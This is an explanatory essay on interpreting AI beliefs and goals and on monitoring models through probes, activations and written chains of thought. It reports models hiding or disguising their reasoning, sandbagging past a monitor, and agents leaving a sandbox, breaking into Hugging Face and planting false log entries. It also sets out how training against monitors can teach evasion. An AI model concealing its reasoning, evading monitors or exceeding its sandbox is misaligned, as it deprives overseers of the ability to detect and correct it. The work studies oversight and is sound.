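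A model can have a goal, too, that isn't currently affecting its activity. Suppose a model tends to falsify its results whenever it can't pass a test honestly. That tendency may have no effect on its activations during a conversation about gardening, in which case even a perfect log of the conversation would contain no evidence of it. Engineers also have the weights, but they can't simply look up a goal there. They usually have to find an input that activates it, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did when they had two models with different hidden goals each deny having one particular goal.

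### Lewis's problem of Karl

Thought logging is a new version of an older philosophical problem. In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagines that someone knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, covering every particle in his body, his whole history, and how one physical event depends on another. None of these facts is labelled as a belief. Lewis states the task as "solve for the rest", which means using the physical facts to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

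Lewis takes six constraints on the solution from common-sense ideas about people. In the method he prefers, two of these determine Karl's beliefs and desires. Under the Rationalization Principle, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, they should be roughly what ours would have been if we had had his evidence and training. The other constraints mainly connect his attitudes to his language. For example, Karl and the people he talks to should normally want to say a sentence only when it is true.

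Suppose Karl takes an umbrella. Carrying it causes him 1 unit of annoyance, so taking it makes sense if his confidence in rain, multiplied by the annoyance of getting wet, is more than 1. He might be 30 percent confident and put the annoyance of getting wet at 5 units (0.3 × 5 = 1.5), or be 60 percent confident and put it at 2 (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). His action fits both explanations. But if he has just read a reliable forecast giving a 60 percent chance of rain, the principle of charity favours the second, because it attributes to him the confidence that his evidence supports.

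Donald Davidson's version of the problem gives the interpreter less evidence than Lewis's, which also lets the interpreter look inside Karl's head. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson says the evidence can't include detailed information about what a speaker believes, so the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. If Karl says an unfamiliar word whenever sleet falls, the word may mean "sleet", or it may mean "snow" and Karl may be mistaking sleet for snow.

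Lewis was asking how physical facts determine mental ones, not proposing a practical method, and he notes that a real investigator would have only some of the physical facts. Chalmers thinks AI makes the task much more realistic, because engineers can know almost everything about a model's computation. They can also rerun the model under different conditions to see what it would have done, which nobody can do with Karl.

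The facts alone don't supply the constraints needed to interpret them, however. Lewis claims that his principles fit almost every human being, but they may fit a language model badly. It is hard to say what a person would believe if their only experience were reading 15 trillion tokens of news, fiction and lies. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also admits that he had put the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", which would suit Karl only if he were the only one of his kind. An AI's kind might consist of its copies, its earlier versions, or the people whose writing it learned from, and it isn't obvious which.

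### Two tests of what a state represents

Chalmers finds two ideas in most theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. The first, information, is that a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, so a brain cell that fires when an edge is in view represents the edge. The second, use, is that what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do.

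Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees while having 70 as its goal. Both are numbers inside the device, but only the first changes with the room's temperature. If someone alters the first number to 50, the thermostat acts as if the room were colder. If someone alters the second to 80, it heats the room further before it stops. Engineers can tell which number works like a belief and which like a goal by checking both whether each number changes with the room and what the thermostat does when they alter it.

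A state can pass either the information test or the use test and fail the other. In Jonas and Kording's study, for example, transistors carried information about the brightness of the screen but played no direct part in setting it. The information test works better for things that a system perceives than for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. The use test works better for abstract ideas, but it often leaves several interpretations open. Many philosophers therefore combine the two.

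### The board inside an Othello program

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both tests to a network that had learned the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

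The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Its only input was a list of moves such as "C5", with no rules or board. After training, its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they trained another version without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

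For the information test, the team trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong. Small neural networks used as probes got 1.7 percent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 percent when the team trained them on activations from an untrained version of the model.

To test whether the model used an internal board to choose moves, the researchers altered its activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. Across 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that could never occur in a legal game, where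 average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Since the model can't have learned its answers for those boards from examples, this is good evidence that it uses an internal board to choose moves.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from information about the moves. The poor results on the untrained model make this less likely. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, gave a better answer to this objection by finding a linear probe that worked. It classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for a linear probe that classified discs as black or white.

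Suppose the model stores +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for one belonging to the opponent. +1 then means black on Black's turns and white on White's. A linear probe for "black" fails because it would need a positive weight on Black's turns and a negative one on White's, while a probe for "mine" needs only one positive weight. Using "mine" instead of "black", Nanda and colleagues could change which player the model represented as a disc's owner just by adding a direction to the activations, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The first linear probes had failed because researchers used the wrong categories, and a thought log could fail for the same reason.

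The internal board doesn't explain every move. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through the game, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it has a simpler method for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Changing the internal board still changed the model's predictions at that stage, so it apparently uses both methods. A log that always listed the board as the model's reason for a move would therefore be incomplete.

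Li and colleagues also tested which squares mattered to a move by changing each one in turn and measuring how much the model's support for the move fell. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. In a model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as they do in expert play. The researchers suggest that an experienced player could guess the first model's goal from a map of the important squares. This is one of the few hints of how engineers might read a model's goals, though a model can predict expert moves without wanting to win.

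Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and reported that all of them learned the board layout. Othello is an unusually easy case because a short program can calculate the true board after every move, while researchers have no such program for what a chatbot believes about its user.

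### Finding where a model stores a fact

Causal tracing looks for the activations a model uses to produce an answer. Chalmers describes a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and got the answer "Paris". They then scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and the model stopped giving that answer. They restored the original activations at selected places to see which ones brought "Paris" back.

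Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the normal run and 0.1 in the scrambled one, and restoring one middle layer raises it to 0.5. Restoring that layer recovers half of the lost probability, since (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. Restoring the last layer at the last token recovers nearly all of it, but only because the model has already computed the answer by then. More interestingly, restoring certain activations in a middle layer also had a large effect.

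Researchers can then adjust the weights of that layer until the model answers "Rome". This changes a standing attitude, and some of the effects look like those of a changed belief. For instance, the model advises people who want to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. But when the edited model is given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't continue with "The Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably make the connection in both directions, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

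### Chalmers's verdicts and the tools of 2026

Chalmers thinks each of the existing methods provides part of a thought log. Later work has dealt with some of his complaints.

| Method | What Chalmers found lacking in 2025 | What later tools have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Researchers must pick each fact beforehand, the edits are fragile, and the method covers only beliefs | Swaps with the Jacobian lens can test unspoken steps in a model's reasoning, but they often fail |
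| Probes | Researchers must pick each statement and know when it is true, and goals are harder to probe than beliefs | Probes can separate some lies from honest answers, but they still need labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | They need no list of topics, but they mostly find concepts, not statements or attitudes | Attribution graphs show how features affect one another, but don't label any of them as a belief or a goal |

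Some probes can already combine concepts into statements. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024) on texts about where people live. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, ordinary probes can find the names and countries, but not who lives where. Activations for things that belong together share values in one part of the activation space, so a further probe can match Greg with Italy. This method can recover whole statements, but only of kinds the researchers have prepared for.

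Chalmers also considers the reasoning that models write out. It is already in sentences and may mention goals, but it can misrepresent or leave out what led to the answer.

The biggest change since 2025 concerns his complaint that most methods can't find statements nobody had thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders can describe a suspicion or a plan that nobody named beforehand. They make log entries much easier to write, but the entries are still hard to check, especially those about goals.

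### Do AI systems have beliefs at all?

Chalmers argues that engineers can identify belief-like and goal-like states in an AI system without settling whether it has a mind, even if only things with minds have genuine beliefs. They can define these states by what the states do, as with the thermostat. This is enough for safety, since an AI with a merely goal-like state could still cause harm. Interpretability research might help to answer the separate question of whether AI systems have genuine beliefs.

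Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that researchers who judge a language model's intelligence only by its outputs make a mistake similar to the one people made about Clever Hans. Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to unintentional cues from the people around him. His answers were correct, but they didn't show how he reached them. An internal recording could help show this. If a state in the horse's brain varied with his handler's posture and not with the numbers, and that state controlled the tapping, the recording would be evidence against the arithmetic explanation.

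Language models also contradict themselves, and their answers can change with the wording of a question. Chalmers points out that people are often wrong too, and that a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief. When its answers vary, it may have no stable belief on the subject. A good log should then record different judgements at different times rather than combine them into one belief.

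### Is belief the wrong category?

Some philosophers think belief and desire are crude ideas that science should replace even for humans, and AI systems work very differently from humans. Engineers could also predict a model's behaviour from its computation alone, without mentioning beliefs. Chalmers accepts that this may be possible and that such predictions will often be more accurate, but he thinks that people would struggle to follow them and that they wouldn't explain the system's reasons. He expects researchers to refine the categories of belief and desire over time while keeping something like goals and models of the world.

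A log may also leave out differences that matter. Suppose two systems both believe "Ann or Bob has the key". One believes it because it saw Ann take the key, while the other knows only that one of them did. If both learn that Ann doesn't have it, the second will conclude that Bob does, but the first may stop believing that either of them has it. Identical log entries would hide this difference. Chalmers's proposal to record the reasons for each attitude would reveal it, but the log would be longer and harder to produce.

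### Beliefs that depend on the outside world

Chalmers cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On a planet called Twin Earth, a different substance fills the oceans but looks and behaves exactly like water. When a person on Earth and their exact double on Twin Earth both say "water is wet", they are talking about different substances, so what they believe depends partly on their surroundings.

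Suppose two identical copies of an AI receive the same text, "valve 7 is open". One controls a real power station and the other controls a simulation. Only the first copy's state is about a real valve, but their activations are the same, so no recording of the activations could distinguish the two copies.

One remedy is to log facts about the environment too, in this case what each copy was connected to. Another, also from Chalmers, is to log only the part of a belief that depends on the system's internal state, for instance "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Either would probably be good enough for most monitoring. An engineer who wants to know if an AI plans to open a valve can learn that from the internal part, then check separately which valve it controls.

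### Could several logs fit the same facts?

The hardest objection is that there may be no single correct log. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this idea to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who held that there can never be one uniquely correct account of what someone means and believes. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies this to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint, the log will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either find stricter constraints or give up the view that an attitude is whatever the best interpretation assigns.

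Lewis accepted some kinds of indeterminacy. He agreed that there may be more than one way to assign meanings to the parts of a sentence, and that several compromises may be equally good when no interpretation fits perfectly. But he refused to accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He presented this as a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

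Recordings of an AI's internal states rule out some accounts of its beliefs and goals that behaviour alone can't, but they may not rule out enough to settle which account is right. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that when researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour, they can find several distinct ones for the same behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis.

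How much this matters for safety depends on whether the competing logs imply different behaviour. Suppose one log lists a model's goal as helping users, and another lists it as getting high ratings from them. Both may fit everything the model has done so far. But they imply different behaviour when a user would give a high rating to a harmful answer, so engineers can test that case. If two logs imply the same behaviour for every possible input and every possible edit to the activations, choosing between them makes no practical difference. The danger is that two logs imply different behaviour in a situation nobody has tested.

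### What undecidability rules out

Some limits on monitoring are mathematical. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

The proof is by contradiction. If such a program, *H*, existed, someone could write another program, *D*, that takes the text of any program *x* and uses *H* to check whether *x* stops when given its own text as input. If *H* outputs yes, *D* runs forever, and if *H* outputs no, *D* stops. So when *D* is given its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts. *H* is therefore wrong about *D*, which contradicts the assumption that *H* works for every program.

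Rice's theorem extends this result to any property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can correctly decide such a property for all programs. One example is whether any input would make a program print a certain password. The theorem doesn't directly cover how a program arrives at its outputs, so if beliefs depend partly on a system's internal workings, the theorem alone doesn't show that thought logging is impossible. Chalmers raises the narrower possibility that some of a system's attitudes might depend on whether a computation ever stops.

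Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, including programs that may run forever, but they don't prevent an engineer from answering a question about one computation that is certain to end. A pass through Llama always ends after the last layer, and a conversation can't go beyond the model's maximum length. To find out whether a particular run printed the password, the engineer can look at its output. The engineer can also check the result of any calculation on the run's activations, such as a probe's score, because that calculation ends too.

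A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could in principle answer even a question about all of them. But Llama has 128,256¹⁰ possible prompts of exactly ten tokens, or about 10⁵¹, so nobody could try them all. An agent that runs in a loop and can save unlimited notes could act as a general-purpose computer, and the theorems would then apply to questions about what it will ever do. An engineer can still find out what it will do in its next 1,000 steps by running them, if the replies from its surroundings are known.

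### Watching one run and guaranteeing all of them

Monitoring a system is easier than proving it safe because a monitor only has to check the runs that actually happen. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains one particular sequence of ten tokens. A proof of safety would have to cover that sequence even if nobody ever typed it, while a monitor only has to detect the bad behaviour if someone uses the sequence, preferably before the model acts.

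If engineers check a million randomly chosen conversations with a method that would catch any misbehaviour, and they find none, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate in future conversations of the same kind is below about three in a million. Gao used the same formula for false alarms. The estimate does not cover an attacker who knows the ten tokens and can trigger the behaviour every time.

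### How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how much computation it takes to explain a network through its circuits. They look at multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks much like the feed-forward steps in a language model. One of their problems is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, that by itself gives the same answer as the whole network on a given input.

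A researcher can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one may be hard because there are so many candidates. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of neurons, or about 10⁹⁰. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the search problem are NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. Such a method would also solve a huge collection of other problems that they have failed to solve efficiently for decades. The search remains hard for networks with few layers, and in many cases finding even an approximately smallest circuit is hard.

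The paper also distinguishes local circuits, which must match the network on particular known inputs, from global circuits, which must match it on every input. Even checking a candidate global circuit can be hard. If a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs, trying every combination takes about 10³⁰ runs. A circuit that works on all the tested examples may therefore fail on others. The paper uses this to explain why some published circuits seemed to match their networks more closely than they did.

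Engineers can answer some less ambitious questions quickly. For example, they can find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though it may also contain useless ones. Suppose an engineer lists a layer's neurons in any order and removes them from the top. If the network gives its answer with none removed but not with all of them removed, then at some point removing one more neuron must break it. The engineer can find such a point by testing halfway down the list, keeping the half that contains it, and repeating. For the 28,672 neurons in one of Llama's feed-forward steps, this takes about 15 tests.

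The hardness results show only that no fast method is likely to work for every network. The networks that training produces may be easier than the worst case, though Adolfi and colleagues suspect they aren't much easier, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that aren't faithful. The results also don't apply to a monitor that only needs to detect something. For example, a linear probe can flag a lie even if no one has found the smallest circuit that produced it.

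## Can the model's written reasoning serve as the record?

Engineers wouldn't have to work out a model's beliefs and goals from its activations if the model wrote them down. Most leading models now write a chain of thought before they answer or act, and some AI companies run monitors that read it.

### Why the text is an attractive log

A chain of thought is written in sentences, so it can express the attitudes that a list of features leaves out. It also takes up far less space than a recording of activations.

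In 2025 OpenAI reported that a monitor was far better at catching an agent's cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. A reviewer reading only the code might never find a bug that an agent hid in 10,000 new lines, but would have a much easier job if the agent had written "Let's hack" in its reasoning.

On a hard task, the model may also need its written reasoning to reach an answer. In Llama, attention lets each layer use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so information only moves up through the 80 layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which becomes input for the next round. A calculation with more successive steps than 80 layers can hold therefore has to pass through the text.

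### Does the reasoning produce the answer?

A model may also find an answer within its layers and write reasoning to go with it. Researchers can test for this by editing the text. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68". A researcher changes 340 to 350 and lets the model continue. If it answers 418, it is using the written reasoning. If it still answers 408, it either noticed the error or got the answer some other way.

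In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes like this and cut the reasoning short. The answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others, and for most tasks larger models depended on it less.

Written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by asking the same question with and without a hint. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always option A, or had the user suggest a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often gave the answer the hint pointed to, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. Their explanations gave other reasons for the answer and almost never mentioned the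 hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems in writing. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. A reader of the reasoning would have missed most of these hints, even though the training might have made the reasoning more honest.

All these models are now old. A hint can also change a multiple-choice answer without any extra reasoning steps, so the experiments are only weak evidence about plans that require many steps.

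### From faithfulness to monitorability

A chain of thought can omit some causes of an answer and still show that a model is cheating. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, how well a monitor can detect a particular kind of behaviour from the record.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test. In the first, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it affected the answer. In the second, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the third, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

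OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), which multiplies the share of positive cases a monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of positives and clears 90 percent of negatives scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

Monitors generally did better when the model wrote more, and those given the reasoning did much better than those given only actions and answers. However, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, was less useful to them than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought.

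In two of the test environments, the gap remained even then. On one set of health questions, the researchers' changes shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them, much as in Turpin's experiments. Oddly, Astra cited the added material in its final answers more often than Sol did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

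When Astra got around the rules of a programming task, it often described the trick as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but such descriptions make Astra's written reasoning a worse record.

### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's monitorability had decreased, and that the model had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write down incriminating information. The table combines OpenAI's tests with some by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

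| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1 percent | 60.9 percent |
| The same ability, measured by the UK institute | 48 percent | 93 percent |
| Time a person needs for maths problems that the model solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from the reasoning, after the model was told to hide them | Nearly 100 percent | Below 11 percent |

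The first two rows measure a harmless skill, such as alternating capital and small letters, that a model could use to disguise its reasoning. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. An engineer reading that chain of thought would learn nothing about how Astra found the answer.

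The maths result means Astra can do more work without leaving a written trace, though the UK institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. In the last row, OpenAI told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. When it told Astra only that a monitor would read its reasoning, the monitor caught about as many of the wrong answers as when it told Astra nothing.

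Merely mentioning monitoring did have an effect in another test, in which OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. When Astra was told that a monitor would read its reasoning but not its actions, it wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks contained none. A monitor that also had access to its actions caught every attack.

OpenAI then tested whether Astra could hide reasoning it needed. It gave Astra programming work along with a secret maths problem, chosen to take Astra at least 1,000 tokens to solve. Astra had to put the answer in its code without a monitor noticing. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to everything always detected the extra work. This is good evidence that text remains a useful record of difficult reasoning, although the monitor had the advantage of knowing to look for irrelevant maths.

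OpenAI points out that its most worrying results come from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol in other tests. Some of the evidence for the second point comes from OpenAI's monitor, which flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol in simulated versions of 54,218 real coding tasks. If that monitor relied partly on written reasoning, as the one OpenAI uses for its released models does, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning.

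OpenAI hasn't established why Astra has more control over its reasoning. The company is fairly confident that it didn't directly grade the reasoning in training to any significant extent, and it doubts that changes to the model's architecture are responsible. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring a model's written reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts fear Astra's design will encourage other companies to build models that reason without readable text.

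### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the agents had left tens of thousands of messages for one another on an internal server.

OpenAI's security staff also had warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, led them to shut down and replace the compromised server. The people in charge of incident response still didn't realise how significant the messages were. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems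 between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

No chain-of-thought monitor alerted anyone in time, because OpenAI had mainly used such monitors on its employees' coding agents and not on research tests like this one. OpenAI has since extended them, and claims its current system would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems."

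The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI is judging its own monitor, which it expanded after learning what had happened. This is like choosing a probe's threshold on the same examples used to test it. The claim would be stronger if the monitor had also caught a different incident that its designers hadn't studied.

Küsters had already objected, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that detecting something in one transcript isn't the same as raising useful alarms across millions of them. OpenAI's experience supports his concern about false alarms. When OpenAI released Astra, its monitor's highest severity level, for actions that are part of a wider harmful plan, had gone off only by mistake or in staged tests.

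A day's warning is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the first alert in June came two weeks before the breach. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What the investigators could examine

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board.

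The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model, an internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces. The agreed scope didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

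Wijk and colleagues couldn't read all the records in six days, even though they were in plain English. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents analyse the records, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators couldn't rule out that the AI agents doing the analysis had lied to them.

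The written reasoning still contained the kind of information that Chalmers wants in a thought log. Many agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, but this false belief explains much of what they did. The analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, then took part anyway.

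The written reasoning didn't fully settle the agents' motives. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most of them focused more on how the scorer worked. The investigators admit that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

Agents had planted false records of actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts as small tests, and the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false records unless those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, where they openly discussed their attempts to deceive the scorer.

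Neither team describes reading any activations. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched both reports and found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". Henry develops probes, so he has a reason to notice when reports leave them out, but anyone can repeat the search. It shows only that the published explanations don't rely on activations; someone at OpenAI may still have looked at them.

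### Comparing text with activations

The table assumes that the 1,300 transcripts average 3 million tokens, or about 4 billion in total, and that the model has the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B. The real dimensions of OpenAI's research model aren't public.

| | Written reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whatever the model puts into words | Everything the model computes, including while it reads |
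| Storage | 16 gigabytes | 66 terabytes for one layer, 5.2 petabytes for all 80 |
| Legibility | People can read it, but may misunderstand it | People need a probe, a dictionary or another tool, each with its own errors |
| Dependence on the model's own account | High, because the model produces the words | Lower, though a model might learn to change what a monitor reads |

A model's written reasoning records far less than its activations do. Choosing one token from Llama's vocabulary conveys at most 17 bits, while the token's activations at a single layer take up 131,072 bits. Most of those bits are probably of no interest to a monitor, but a model can easily compute something important without writing it down. With the rigged calculator, for example, Claude never mentioned that its own answer conflicted with the calculator's.

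In practice, activations can also be less informative than written reasoning. On the blackmail test, reading Claude's reasoning revealed awareness of being tested in more transcripts than the autoencoder did. Neither kind of record replaces a log of what the agent did to other computers. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors with access to Astra's actions caught much more sabotage than those with access only to its reasoning.

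Outsiders may have trouble getting either record. Companies often show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. The UK institute found that up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks with Astra. The institute could generally understand Astra's original reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

OpenAI is now investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. Henry argues that storing everything a model computes isn't feasible, and prefers probes for chosen concepts. But for the cases that turn out to matter, a company can run the model again on the saved text to recompute its internal states. The false entries in the July transcripts needn't prevent this, because any false result an agent read was still part of its model's input. The pieces missing from the transcripts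 would cause errors, though, and someone would need permission to run the research model again.

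## What happens when the system can affect its own record?

If developers use a monitor's results to train a model, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. Some models can also change their own activations when someone asks them to, without special training.

### The argument about training against alarms

On their If Anyone Builds It web page, Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if researchers did learn to read an AI's thoughts. They think it would help but wouldn't solve the problem. Their reasoning comes to this:

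1. An alarm goes off when a model has a bad thought, such as that it would be useful to deceive its operators.
2. The developers train the model until the alarm stops going off.
3. That training rewards the model for hiding the thought as much as for losing it.
4. The reason for the thought remains, because a capable AI whose preferences differ from its operators' really would get more of what it prefers by subverting them.
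5. So the alarm stops, but the danger doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant the first premise for the sake of argument, but they think researchers would need extreme luck to build alarms that catch even a fraction of deceptive thoughts. Probes have since caught lies by models with hidden goals, though researchers had planted those goals.

The second premise is a prediction about companies, and it doesn't always hold. OpenAI has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But developers can also train against a record by accident, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

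A toy model shows why the third premise is plausible. Suppose a layer has two activations, and a probe with weights *w* = (1, 0) reads only the first. The bad thought gives (1, 0), and its absence gives (0, 0). The developers add a penalty for setting off the probe:

training error = task error + λ × max(0, *w* · *h*)

Training can remove the penalty by moving the activations to (0, 0), which loses the thought, or to (0, 1), which keeps it where the probe doesn't measure it. If later layers use the thought to do better on the task, the total error is lower at (0, 1), so training favours hiding the thought. If the thought doesn't help with the task, the total error is the same at both points.

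*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that was trained with rewards to answer falsely and seemed to have lost information about the truth, but still contained it. Truth probes trained only on honest contexts had an AUROC near zero at the last layer, meaning they almost always ranked false examples above true ones. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000. In honest contexts, the true answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe trained only on them can learn to detect either.

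Other researchers have used a lie detector during training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that this can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. The detector responded strongly to whether an answer was true, but it also relied on some irrelevant cues, and the researchers could mislead it with an answer they wrote by hand. A model in training might come across similar answers and be rewarded for them. The kind of monitor also matters. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which monitors that score single tokens became highly vulnerable, while attention probes and probes that take the maximum score held up. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on written reasoning as inconsistent. The third premise is therefore true of only some monitors and some training.

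The fourth premise has the least direct evidence, because it concerns a mature AI that nobody has built. But ordinary cheating can create a similar incentive. Suppose that cheating passes a programming test 90 percent of the time, that passing earns 1 point, and that an alarm subtracts 1 point. The alarm goes off for 95 percent of open cheating, 5 percent of hidden cheating, and no honest work.

| What the model does | Average reward if honest work passes 60 percent of the time | Average reward if honest work passes 90 percent of the time |
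|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Cheats openly | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Cheats and hides it | 0.85 | 0.85 |

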